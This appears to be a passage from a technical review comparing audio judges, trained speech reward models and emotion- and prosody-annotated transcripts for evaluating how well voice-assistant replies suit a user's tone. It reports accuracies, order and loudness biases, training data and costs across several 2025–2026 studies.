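The first two columns allow a rough prediction of how well each model should judge. Let *p* be its accuracy on perception and *m* its accuracy on response mapping. With two options at each stage, the final choice is right if both stages are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

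expected accuracy = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.765 × 0.966 + 0.235 × 0.034, or about 75%. That is almost exactly what it scored in two steps, but 9 points above its score when judging directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro should have scored 78%, but it scored 18 points less when judging directly. These models could recognize the emotion and choose a suitable reply, but they often failed to do both in a single judgment.

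GPT-4o had a different problem. It chose well when it knew the emotion but was poor at recognizing it, so its expected accuracy was only 58%, and working in two steps would barely help. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar direct scores even though they failed for different reasons, so a developer needs to know why a judge fails before trying to fix it.

Miller and colleagues also counted the items on which a model passed both probes but still picked the wrong reply, which they call "Potemkin" failures. These made up 26% of items for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Counting only the items where it passed both probes, Gemini 3 Pro picked the wrong reply 26% of the time, and DeSTA2.5-Audio did so 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

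Some of these failures may come from lucky guesses on the probes. If Gemini 3 Pro guessed whenever it didn't recognize the emotion, its 76.5% on perception would include 23.5 points of lucky guesses, nearly a third of its correct answers. A correct guess doesn't show that the model could have judged the reply. The two-step results are stronger evidence because they include every label the model produced.

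The models struggled with both probes on conversations. Gemini 3 Pro, when given the instruction, named the user's emotion correctly on 88.9% of turns. A typical conversation has about five user turns, so if errors were independent, it would get all of them right only about 55% of the time. Even with the correct emotion written beside every turn, it picked the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.3% of the time. The models also had trouble identifying which of the assistant's failures had upset the user.

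Conversation length doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. In an earlier version of the task, the user's last turn was enough to determine the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn, both with one context and the instruction to focus on tone.

### How far the audit applies

Nearly all the speech in the audit is synthetic. Miller and colleagues repeated the single-sentence tests with recordings of human speakers, and each model showed almost the same mix of successes and failures. They didn't repeat the conversation tests this way. To check whether the Gemini models benefited from having helped to write the material, they replaced Gemini's annotations of the conversations with GPT's, and the ranking of the judges stayed much the same.

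The emotions were also clearer than they often are in everyday speech. For single sentences, the team kept only obviously contrasting pairs. For conversations, a program discarded recordings in which it couldn't detect the intended emotion. Mild annoyance may therefore be harder to judge than the results suggest. The human scores are only a rough guide to this difficulty, since they come from nine students who each judged just 50 items.

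For a voice assistant, the bigger limitation is that the audit tests whether a judge uses the *user's* tone. The audit's two replies differ in wording, and the judge has to decide which wording suits the way the user spoke. In the running example, the replies differ only in how the assistant sounds, so passing or failing the audit doesn't show whether a judge can tell the warm reply from the brisk one.

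### Comparing the delivery of two recordings

*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to judging a reply's delivery. It has 5,175 pairs of recordings from public speech collections. For each pair, the judge receives one requirement, such as whispering or stressing a particular word, and decides which recording meets it better. The requirements cover style, emphasis, speaking rate, and whether the speaker sounds like a given age group or gender.

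In many pairs, both recordings meet the requirement or neither does. The next table separates these ties from pairs with a winner. Six people rated 50 pairs for each requirement.

| Requirement | People: winner | People: tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash: winner | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tie | GPT-4o Audio: winner | GPT-4o Audio: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 69.0% | 3.8% |
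| Emphasis | 95.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 38.7% | 77.5% | 35.5% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 75.3% | 84.9% | 43.4% | 65.3% | 13.2% |
| Speaking rate | 91.0% | – | 88.9% | – | 77.6% | – |

Across all five requirements, people averaged 79.2%, Gemini 61.5% and GPT-4o 46.4%. The five models tested averaged 32 points below people. But most of Gemini's shortfall came from ties. When there was a winner, Gemini was within about 13 points of people on every requirement and ahead of them on age.

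These results are more favorable to audio judges than the audit's. Gemini 2.5 Flash uses the sound when it is given a specific requirement and two recordings that clearly differ. But it fails on ties, which makes its preference labels less reliable, because it will pick a winner even when two replies are equally warm or equally brisk. Gemini also picked a winner in most of the pairs that Chandra and colleagues' annotators had rated "both bad".

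Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs in which both speakers say the same words with pairs in which the words differ. On style, Gemini's accuracy was 83.8% when the words were the same and 36.6% when they differed. People scored 86.0% and 85.3%. The team concludes that models rely heavily on the text when judging style.

Ties probably explain most of that drop. People's scores for same and different words are identical to their scores for winners and ties, which suggests that the pairs with the same words all had a winner and the pairs with different words were all ties. In the full benchmark, the published percentages imply that about 360 of the 1,440 style pairs have the same words. If all of those have a winner, the other 1,080 consist of 360 with a winner and 720 ties. It is then possible to work out how the judges did on pairs with a winner:

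| Judge | Same words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | about 74% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.2% | about 72% |

On this reading, different words lowered Gemini's score by about 10 points instead of 47, and didn't lower GPT-4o's at all. The large drop would then mainly reflect the judges' tendency not to call ties. Separate results for winners and ties within each group would settle whether this reading is right.

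For emphasis, the pattern was reversed, with Gemini scoring 43.5% when the words were the same and 56.4% when they were different. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the rhythm of a different sentence can make the stress easier to detect, whereas with identical sentences the judge has to compare small changes in the pitch, loudness and length of one word. The mix of ties may also have affected this comparison. If the explanation is right, an audio judge could have trouble with two replies that differ only in whether the assistant stresses "Thursday's" or "cancelled".

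### Small differences in speed and pronunciation

GPT-4o scored 77.6% on speaking rate in the test by Jeon and colleagues, but only 46.9% in the test by Manakul and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues compared recordings of the same words from a collection with labelled speaking rates. Manakul and colleagues paired audiobook recordings by the same reader and calculated which had more speech sounds per second. The differences in speed were probably smaller in the audiobook pairs, which people also found harder, scoring 77.8% on them and 91.0% in the other test. GPT-4o may notice when someone speaks unusually fast but miss ordinary variation.

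Manakul and colleagues also tested pronunciation. They used 200 pairs of recordings, each with a dictionary recording of a word and GPT-4o-Audio's attempt at the same word, and the judge had to decide whether the pronunciations matched. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for people.

They then tried to help the judge by adding transcripts, so it wouldn't have to recognize the words itself, or by joining the two recordings into one file.

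| Input to GPT-4o-Audio | Pronunciation | Speaking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two recordings | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| With a recognizer's transcripts | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| With correct transcripts | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Joined into one file | 66.0% | 54.2% |
| People | 69.5% | 77.8% |

Correct transcripts helped the judge assess pronunciation, perhaps because the word indicates which sounds to expect. But they made the judge do worse than guessing on speaking rate. It may have relied on a misleading clue in the text, such as the length of each sentence. This resembles Qwen2.5-Omni's drop on neutral sentences. Adding a transcript to the audio can therefore make a judge less accurate.

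Joining the recordings brought accuracy on pronunciation close to the human level but left a large gap on speed. The best result for speed, 63.7%, came from joining the test pair and placing four labelled examples before it. Jeon and colleagues also tried joining recordings and saw no substantial difference in accuracy, so the method may not help with other models or requirements.

### The order of the recordings

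When a judge can't detect a difference, the order of the recordings may decide its verdict. Manakul and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. When GPT-4o-Audio compared the content of replies, its verdict did not depend on the order for 89.8% of pairs. When it compared speaking rates, it chose whichever recording came second for 49.2% of pairs. A developer who ran both orders and kept only consistent verdicts would lose nearly half the speaking-rate pairs to this bias alone.

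The bias was also stronger when the comparison was harder. On synthesized speech that people had rated for naturalness, GPT-4o-Audio was more likely to choose by presentation order when the two clips had similar ratings. This matters for preference labels because two samples from the same assistant often sound similar.

Jeon and colleagues found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first recording on all five requirements. SpeechJudge, a model fine-tuned to pick the more natural of two recordings, favoured the second. Its accuracy was 29.4 points higher on average when the right answer came second. A developer who always put the newer assistant's reply second would give it a large advantage with SpeechJudge and a disadvantage with Qwen2.5-Omni.

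### When the sound has the wrong effect

A judge can also respond to the sound in ways that listeners wouldn't. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges on recordings altered in loudness, richness of content and emotional delivery. The judges consistently gave louder audio higher ratings, favoured content-rich speech more than people did, and rated quality differently depending on the emotional delivery.

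In the case of the distressed user, an audio judge that prefers louder speech could produce labels that are worse than random. The warm reply is softer than the bright, brisk one, so the judge might regularly choose the brisk one. A transcript judge would at least call a tie or guess.

The judge's stated reasons probably won't reveal the problem. Huo and colleagues found that the explanations rarely mentioned the feature of the sound that had changed the verdict and relied on a few stock terms instead. A developer can test for the loudness bias by giving the judge two copies of one recording at different volumes, in both orders, and counting how often it picks the louder copy.

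## Audio judges trained on speech preferences

General-purpose audio models often fail to use the sound of a reply, so several teams have trained audio models specifically to judge speech. Training takes thousands of labelled examples. Ge and colleagues derived the labels for their judge, SageLM, from an existing set of text ratings and from the settings of speech synthesizers instead of collecting them from listeners.

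### How SageLM learns to judge

The team started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open audio model. Each training example gives the model one criterion (such as helpfulness), the user's request as text, and recordings of two replies. The target is a written verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie") and a reason. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each successive word of the target more probable.

The content examples come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 written instructions with four answers to each. GPT-4 had already rated the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Ge and colleagues turned these ratings into speech comparisons in four steps:

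1. They removed requests that involved maths, code or several languages.
2. Seven speech synthesizers read the answers aloud.
3. They discarded recordings for which Whisper's word error rate was above 20%, with a stricter limit for replies of more than 400 words.
4. They converted the ratings into verdicts on pairs, and a language model rewrote GPT-4's comments as comparisons.

In the delivery examples, the user asks for an emotion, a male or female voice, or a cartoon character such as Donald Duck. Sometimes the user only implies the emotion, for example by announcing a lottery win. A synthesizer produced each reply with either a right or a wrong setting, and those settings determined the label. For instance, a surprised reply to the lottery winner is labeled as better than a sad one.

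The full dataset has 324,774 comparisons. The training set includes 316,544 on content but only 4,270 on delivery, so the team trained the model on content first and added delivery in a second stage. Ge and colleagues report the effect of each stage on a smaller version with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Content accuracy | Delivery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| First stage | 70.6% | 30.0% |
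| Both stages | 69.9% | 93.4% |

The first stage nearly doubled accuracy on content but lowered it on delivery. Although the model received recordings throughout, learning to judge the words of spoken replies did not teach it to judge their sound. A small number of delivery examples then greatly improved its accuracy on delivery, at least on test pairs built the same way.

### Written reasons compared with rewards

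Ge and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and a score from 1 to 5, then receives a reward:

reward = exp(−(*ŝ* − *s*)² / 2σ²) + 0.5*f*

Here *s* is the reference score, *ŝ* is the model's score, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as *ŝ* moves away from *s*. The value of *f* is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning supports the score. When the team checked 100 outputs by hand, the explanation contradicted the score in 39 of them. Human evaluators found that explanations from SageLM, which was trained on written reasons, matched its verdicts 90.89% of the time.

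In early trials, a model trained with reinforcement learning compared replies about as well as one fine-tuned on verdicts alone, and a model fine-tuned on verdicts with reasons did better than both. But the model trained on reasons had the advantage of learning from GPT-4's explanations. A fairer test would apply reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from written reasons.

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this with a judge of translated speech. Its reward also ignored the explanations, yet they seem to have improved, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make explanations worse. Listeners compared explanations from before and after reinforcement learning in cases where the overall verdict was the same. They preferred the audible evidence in the later explanation in 11 of 28 judgments, preferred the earlier one once, and found no meaningful difference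 in the other 16.

A consistent explanation can still be wrong about how a reply sounds. GPT-4's comments on UltraFeedback were about written answers, but for most of SageLM's delivery examples, a text model wrote the reasons from the correct label and the replies' words, without hearing either recording.

### Agreement on content

SageLM's headline result is 82.79% agreement with people, compared with 75.37% for GPT-4o reading Whisper's transcripts and 56.59% for the best untrained open audio model. These are half-credit scores averaged over four criteria, all of which concern content:

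| Judge | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SageLM | 84.07% | 81.78% | 83.61% | 81.68% | 82.79% |
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 74.91% | 74.27% | 75.27% | 77.02% | 75.37% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 58.06% | 55.31% | 56.50% | 56.50% | 56.59% |

SageLM's 7.42-point lead over the transcript judge therefore does not come from judging delivery better. In plain accuracy, SageLM averages 71.3%, the transcript judge 61.3% and the untrained model 38.7%.

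Much of the lead may come from training rather than from hearing the replies. SageLM learned from hundreds of thousands of labels made the same way as those in the test set, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. To separate the two effects, Ge and colleagues could have fine-tuned a text model on transcripts of the same replies with the same labels. If it had also reached about 83%, the audio would have added little on these criteria. They did test PandaLM, a text model trained as a judge on other data, and it averaged 62.3%.

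The team manually checked that the test labels matched human preferences. People who check a proposed label may accept some that they would not have chosen themselves, so agreement with listeners who labelled the pairs from scratch could be lower than the reported agreement with people.

### Agreement on delivery

The delivery results are separate, and SageLM's improvement over the untrained model is much larger:

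| What the request calls for | SageLM accuracy | Untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 95.8% | 39.5% |
| Male or female voice | 98.6% | 40.9% |
| Cartoon character's voice | 99.3% | 43.4% |
| Emotion implied by the request | 97.3% | 35.1% |
| Emotion and gender together | 82.7% | 28.4% |

SageLM's half-credit scores on these tests show that its only errors were mistaking a win for a tie or a tie for a win. When the team reversed the order of the replies, it gave the same verdict for 96.1% of delivery pairs and 85.0% of content pairs.

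Ge and colleagues don't report how many pairs were ties, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. They describe sampling pairs with two right replies, one right and one wrong, and two wrong in the ratio 8:1:1. If that is literally what they did, nine pairs in ten were ties, and a judge that always called a tie would be 90% accurate. But they also write that each example has one right and one wrong reply, which would mean there were no ties.

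The team did not score the transcript judge on delivery because it does not use audio. Its score would still have been useful, since a high one would have shown that the test had too many ties.

The result for implied emotion is the most relevant to the user whose father is in hospital, because she doesn't ask for a particular tone. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 implied-emotion pairs.

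### What SageLM's labels leave out

GPT-4 judged the UltraFeedback answers as text, so SageLM learned which answers suit a reader. The training set can therefore give an audio judge the preferences of a text judge, such as any preference for long answers.

Discarding recordings with high word error rates removes many bad labels, since a reply with missing words may no longer deserve its original rating. But it also removes examples of unintelligible speech, which a judge should learn to mark down. The filter may also discard expressive speech that people understand but Whisper transcribes incorrectly. An audio judge has its clearest advantage over a transcript judge on these expressive replies.

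Voice assistants are trained on different synthetic voices, so Ge and colleagues gave SageLM the user's request as text to make the comparison fair. As a result, SageLM, like a transcript judge, can't detect how the user sounded.

The delivery labels record what the synthesizer was supposed to do, which may differ from what a listener hears. They also cover only broad contrasts. For a request that calls for a happy voice, the wrong reply is neutral, sad, fearful or angry. SageLM's emotion settings include "sad" but not "warm" or "gentle". If two replies to the distressed user both had the "sad" setting, the label would be a tie even if one sounded comforting and the other miserable.

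### WavReward

In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that takes a recording of both the user's turn and the assistant's reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 5.

The training data comes from a set of 30,000 synthetic dialogues. GPT-4 wrote three kinds of reply to each user turn, and the score followed from the kind:

| Content | Delivery | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 |
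| Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Any | 1 |

Under this scheme, the warm reply to the distressed user would get 5 and the brisk one 3. The team removed recordings with a word error rate above 5% and used an emotion detector to discard clips that didn't match their labels. Five people then checked and corrected the text, speech and scores.

WavReward is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward much like the one above. On test dialogues of the same kind, it gave the right score for 90.8% of content items, 97.5% of emotion items and 74.3% of items where the user only implied the suitable tone. GPT-4o-audio was right for 69.4%, 58.5% and 53.6%.

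Ji and colleagues also recorded 120 real conversations with two assistants, LLaMA-Omni and Kimi-Audio. WavReward was 80.8% accurate on these, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio. When five people compared the two judges' scores for the same conversations, they found WavReward's more reasonable 77% of the time.

Those figures are encouraging, but the team describes LLaMA-Omni's replies as mostly poor and Kimi-Audio's as mostly good, so a judge could do well just by telling the two assistants apart. The team also did not test a transcript judge, so the results don't show how much of the score depended on sound.

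Written reasoning also mattered for WavReward, whose accuracy on the real conversations fell to 59.1% without it, barely above the 56.7% of a model fine-tuned on scores alone. In both projects the best judge was one that learned to write out its reasons, although Ge and colleagues prefer fine-tuning and Ji and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning.

### Trained judges from 2026

Newer projects train judges for other aspects of speech. *GSRM (2026)*, for example, introduces a speech reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Three other projects each get their labels in a different way.

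*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built about 13,000 pairs of dialogues in which one version is designed to be better. In most pairs, the better version is a real recording and the other is a synthetic version with the same words. In the rest, both versions are synthetic, and the better one is written in a conversational style while the other is written in a formal style. The trained model chose the version designed to be better 96.7% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

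Three people rated each of 75 pairs. On the 20 pairs chosen at random, they agreed with the built-in labels 76.7% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model matches the labels better than people do. The model may have learned to recognize real recordings rather than which version listeners prefer. This matters because a voice assistant's replies are all synthetic. On pairs in which both versions were synthetic, SDiaReward scored 97.2%, slightly below Gemini's 98.8%.

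Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a judge that passes a conversation only if the assistant's replies make sense and come without long delays or inappropriate interruptions. The training data includes 6,361 synthetic conversations, whose timing the team could control exactly, and 389 real ones that experts labelled by hand.

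The trained judge was 98.5% accurate on synthetic conversations like those in its training data, but 77.3% accurate on real conversations between people and machines, where GPT-4o scored 68.2%. The 77.3% and 68.2% figures are consistent with a test of 44 conversations, which would put the trained judge ahead by about four. On conversations between two people, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 92.5% against 86.8%, but the trained judge did better on a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad conversations.

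*SpeechCritic* uses human labels more directly. Huo and colleagues had Japanese listeners compare two spoken translations of an English recording, with three verdicts per pair. The researchers used 315 of these pairs to find which acoustic measurements, such as differences in duration, predicted the verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled more than 10,000 further pairs from the audio, with predictions from those measurements as hints.

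The hints made Gemini call ties more often on aspects such as emotion and timing. Without them, it called ties only 19.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people. The hints did not detectably change its accuracy on the overall winner.

The best judge trained on Gemini's labels picked the listeners' overall winner in 73.9% of the 290 test pairs. Gemini without hints scored 71.3%, so the difference could easily be chance. But the trained judge has only 7 billion parameters, and before training it was right just 13.1% of the time, mostly because it didn't follow the instructions. After training, it was right 85.9% of the time when all three listeners agreed and 56.9% when they split two to one, so some of its errors are on pairs with no clear winner.

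### New voices and new tasks

Trained judges seem to work fairly well on new voices. Lu and colleagues tested SDiaReward on three synthesizers absent from its training data, and it ranked the real recording higher in 90.9–98.3% of pairs. *SpeechCritic* also reports transfer between languages. A judge trained only on Japanese speech scored 65.9% on Spanish, almost the same as the 66.0% for one trained on Spanish. SageLM also kept its lead over the transcript judge on real replies in the AlpacaEval test described earlier.

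The task stayed much the same in each case, though. On Lu and colleagues' dialogues, SageLM chose the intended winner 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. SpeechJudge, the naturalness judge, scored 54.6%, and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a model called AudioReasoner scored 58.3%.

This isn't a fair measure of how well SageLM labels ordinary replies. It was trained on pairs of single replies, while these dialogues have several turns, and its criteria never included preferring real recordings to synthetic ones. But SageLM also scored only 49.6% on the pairs that contrast conversational and formal wording, where the cascade scored 75.2%. The answer to those pairs is often clear from the words alone, so SageLM's low score can't be due only to failing to detect fine differences in sound.

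A developer who wants labels for warmth therefore can't rely on a judge's high scores for emotion, gender or character voices. They could instead collect a few hundred pairs in which the assistant says the same words in different ways, and have several listeners label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict. The developer should then score the judge separately on ties and on pairs with a clear winner.

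## Transcripts annotated with emotion, prosody and timing

To account for sound without training an audio judge, developers can measure how each reply sounds with separate tools, write the measurements as text, and give them to a text judge along with the transcript. The judge doesn't receive the recording, but what it reads can now differ between two replies with the same words.

Text models seem well suited to judging replies from annotated transcripts. In Miller and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always picked the suitable reply to a single sentence when it was given the correct emotion in writing. Measuring what goes into the annotations is harder, because developers have to decide what to measure and their tools have to measure it accurately.

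### Tags, descriptions, numbers and timings

The table shows several ways to write down the warm and brisk replies to the user whose father is in hospital. The values are made up. LUFS is a loudness scale on which less negative numbers mean louder sound.

| Form | Warm reply | Brisk reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transcript | "I'm so sorry. Shall I write to everyone and cancel for you?" | The same |
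| Emotion tag | [sad] | [happy] |
| Free description | Soft and reassuring, with a pause after the apology | Bright and efficient, like an order confirmation |
| Feature record | Sad 0.6, neutral 0.4; average pitch 170 Hz; loudness −27 LUFS; 120 words per minute | Happy 0.7, neutral 0.3; average pitch 215 Hz; loudness −18 LUFS; 210 words per minute |
| Word timings | "sorry" ends at 1.5 s, "Shall" starts at 2.7 s, "you" ends at 6.0 s | "sorry" ends at 0.7 s, "Shall" starts at 0.8 s, "you" ends at 3.4 s |

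With the emotion tags, the judge can reason that a happy voice doesn't suit bad news and pick the warm reply. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of emotions and could easily label both replies "neutral", which would help no more than the plain transcript. The feature record would still help, because it would show that one reply is slower and quieter than the other.

A free-text description of tone can include words such as "reassuring" that most lists of emotions lack. But an audio model has to write the description, and it may infer the tone from the words spoken rather than from the voice, as an audio judge might.

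Signal-processing software can measure pitch and loudness without interpreting the words, but it is hard to know what the measurements mean. An average pitch of 170 Hz is high for some voices and low for others. If both replies come from one assistant with one voice, the judge can compare them directly. If they come from two assistants, a difference in pitch may reflect only the choice of voices.

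The recognizer's word timings show a 1.2-second pause after the warm apology and almost none after the brisk one, but they can't convey tone.

### What TRACE records

TRACE, the system by Chandra and colleagues, makes one feature record for each reply. In a published example, the assistant recites "Madam, in Eden, I'm Adam" and then tries to say the sentence in reverse order:

| Part of the record | Tool | Values for this reply |
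|---|---|---|
| Words | Whisper-large-v3 | A 26-word transcript |
| Emotion | emotion2vec, an emotion classifier | Neutral 1.0, eight other categories 0 |
| Accent | A classifier that compares the voice with 16 accents | US 0.691, Canadian 0.427, Scottish 0.158 |
| Sound quality, from 1 to 5 | Models that predict listeners' ratings | Signal 4.48, background 4.70, overall 4.31 and 4.20 |
| Pitch | Audio-processing software | Average 139 Hz, standard deviation 25 Hz, and 20 values over time |
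| Loudness | Audio-processing software | Average −18.8 LUFS, standard deviation 4.2, and 20 values over time |
| Speed | Audio-processing software | 170 words per minute, or 206 without the pauses |

A judge can tell from this record that the voice is clear, probably American and emotionally flat, but not which words the assistant stressed. At 170 words per minute, 26 words take about nine seconds, so the 20 pitch values are roughly half a second apart, and the record doesn't link them to particular words. If one assistant stressed "Thursday's" and another stressed "cancelled" in the same sentence, their records could be almost identical.

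The judge receives the two records and the user's request as text, then gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery. Its prompt includes the scale for sound quality scores (1 to 5, higher is better) but no typical values for pitch, loudness or speed. TRACE also makes no record of the user's voice, so the judge can't tell whether a cheerful reply was appropriate unless the wording of the request conveys the user's mood.

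### Voice quality and delivery with TRACE

Chandra and colleagues compared TRACE with a transcript judge and an audio judge, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on their relabelled versions of SpeakBench and S2S-Arena. The last column again shows the accuracy of a judge that always gives the most common label.

| Dataset and verdict | Transcript judge | Audio judge | TRACE | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
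| SpeakBench: content | 60.4% | 62.5% | 63.2% | 29% |
| SpeakBench: voice quality | 39.8% | 45.6% | 50.4% | 29% |
| SpeakBench: delivery | 29.8% | 21.4% | 39.6% | 77% |
| S2S-Arena: content | 57.0% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 26% |
| S2S-Arena: voice quality | 55.1% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 52% |
| S2S-Arena: delivery | 35.4% | 37.7% | 48.1% | 55% |

TRACE's clearest success is voice quality on SpeakBench, where it was 10.6 points more accurate than the transcript judge. The gain can't be explained by guessing the most common label, because no label is common enough there. When the team removed the sound quality scores from the record, accuracy fell to 40.2%, almost exactly the transcript judge's level, so TRACE's judge was evidently using those scores. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini, the gain was larger, from 32.1% to 50.0%. TRACE did not improve on the transcript judge for voice quality on S2S-Arena, but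 the human labels for that verdict were too inconsistent for a proper test.

The delivery results are harder to interpret. TRACE scored well above both rivals on each dataset, which Chandra and colleagues describe as "strong fidelity", but it scored below what a judge would get by ignoring its input and always answering "both bad". That judge would be right 77.1% of the time on SpeakBench and 55.1% on S2S-Arena, which is 37 and 7 points higher than TRACE.

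TRACE may have beaten its rivals just by rejecting both replies more often. Suppose a judge picks its answers at random, saying "both bad" with probability *s* and otherwise choosing equally among the other three labels. If *b* is the share of pairs that the annotator marked "both bad", then

expected accuracy = *sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)/3

On SpeakBench, where *b* is 0.771, the random judge would match TRACE's 39.6% by answering "both bad" 46% of the time. On S2S-Arena, where *b* is 0.551, it would have to answer "both bad" 83% of the time to match TRACE's 48.1%. These figures don't prove that TRACE was guessing, but the scores alone don't show that annotations helped the judge tell good delivery from bad.

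Average accuracy across the four labels would be a fairer measure, because a judge that always gave the same answer would score only 25%. Accuracy on only the 190 pairs across both datasets that have a winner on delivery would also be fairer.

Individual cases are more encouraging. For the film-trailer request described earlier, TRACE and the annotator both chose the deep, human-sounding recital of the alphabet. In the S2S-Arena example where the transcript judge rated both replies' delivery good, TRACE agreed with the annotator that it was bad. But Chandra and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it works.

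### Which measurements affected the delivery verdicts

Chandra and colleagues also removed one group of features at a time and repeated the test. They attribute changes of up to about 3 points to randomness in Gemini's output.

| Record given to the judge | SpeakBench delivery | S2S-Arena delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| Without emotion | 46.2% | 32.8% |
| Without accent | 38.9% | 46.5% |
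| Without sound quality | 42.4% | 50.6% |
| Without pitch, loudness and speed | 38.9% | 49.7% |

Removing the emotion scores lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on S2S-Arena and raised it by 6.6 on SpeakBench. Many S2S-Arena requests call for an emotional response, so a score of "neutral 1.0" may have given the judge a good reason to reject a reply. SpeakBench more often asks for things such as whispering, whistling or changes of speed, which emotion scores don't measure. The scores may have distracted the judge there, or led it to accept replies that failed in other ways.

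Removing pitch, loudness and speed made no clear difference on either dataset. This is surprising for SpeakBench, where about a third of the instructions concern prosody and delivery. The judge may have been unable to interpret the raw numbers, or the numbers may not have captured what the user asked for. For example, if a user asks the assistant to count down slowly and then speed up, an average of 100 words per minute doesn't show whether it complied.

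A developer could try replacing the raw numbers with comparisons, such as "20% slower than this assistant's usual pace", or measuring the speed of each sentence separately. Either change would need its own test, because these results provide little evidence of how a judge would handle better-presented measurements.

### What the annotations cost

Chandra and colleagues put the cost of judging SpeakBench at $4.16 with TRACE, $2.76 with the transcript judge and $12.53 with the audio judge. At those rates, judging 100,000 pairs would cost about $840 with TRACE, $560 with the transcript judge and $2,520 with the audio judge.

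Most of the audio judge's bill, $10.95, was for audio input. TRACE avoids that charge, but its longer text prompt cost $2.83, compared with $1.28 for the transcript judge. The measuring tools add little to the cost. Whisper and the tools together ran for 1.05 hours on a local graphics processor, which the team estimated was worth $0.42 at rental prices. Whisper alone took 0.63 hours, worth an estimated $0.26.

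These figures exclude the work of choosing and maintaining the tools, and they depend on one model's prices. Still, the extra cost over plain transcripts is small enough that the SpeakBench result alone could justify it for a developer who cares about voice quality.

### Annotated transcripts against raw audio

*MTalk-Bench* compares annotated transcripts directly with recordings. It uses multi-turn conversations in which the assistant has to respond to words, tone or background sounds. Language-model judges assessed the replies from the raw audio and, separately, from speech recognizer transcripts with added tags such as "[laughs]".

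On tone and background sounds, judges given annotated transcripts often had a Spearman correlation with human listeners above 0.85, but the correlation dropped to near zero when the judges used raw audio. If these correlations compare rankings of the benchmark's eleven sets of replies (from ten models and a human baseline), the individual values are imprecise, since chance alone could produce anything between about −0.6 and 0.6. A rise from near zero to above 0.85 would still be hard to attribute to chance.

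How strongly this result supports automatic labelling depends on whether people or software wrote the tags. For the benchmark's dialogue scripts, two human annotators added the emotional cues and background sounds, and a third resolved their disagreements. The main text does not identify the source of the tags on the assistants' replies. If people tagged those replies by ear, they had already done the hardest part of the work, and the result shows only that a text model can use correct tags. If software wrote the tags, the result is much stronger evidence for a pipeline that needs no listeners.

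The distinction matters less for the user's side of a scripted conversation. A developer who asks an actor to sound worried, or mixes an alarm into the recording, already knows the right tag and can pass it to the judge with no extra work. But the developer doesn't know in advance how the assistant's reply will sound.

### Separate tools for the user and the assistant

Yang and colleagues built an automatic judge in which Whisper transcribes the user and the assistant. Separate classifiers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age group and gender, and an audio model called AudioReasoner writes a short description of the assistant's tone. GPT-4.1 reads all of this and scores the reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the user's words and voice.

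The team worried that the classifiers would infer the user's mood from the words, so they trained the classifiers on recordings of each sentence spoken in several styles, a method they call PolyTone. If the same sentence is labeled happy in one recording and angry in another, the classifier can't predict the label from the words and has to learn from the voice.

The test of the judge used 200 requests from each of four categories, with replies from speech synthesizers and voice assistants. Three experts scored each reply. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each automatic judge's scores and the experts' scores. Every version of the text judge also received both transcripts.

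| Other information given to the judge | User's emotion | User's sarcasm | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for the user | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| True labels, plus a description of the reply's tone | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| True labels, plus an emotion tag for the reply | 0.712 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| True labels, plus both | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Classifiers' labels for the user, plus a description of the reply's tone | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
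| The same, but without PolyTone training | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| Audio judge, with recordings only | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.618 |

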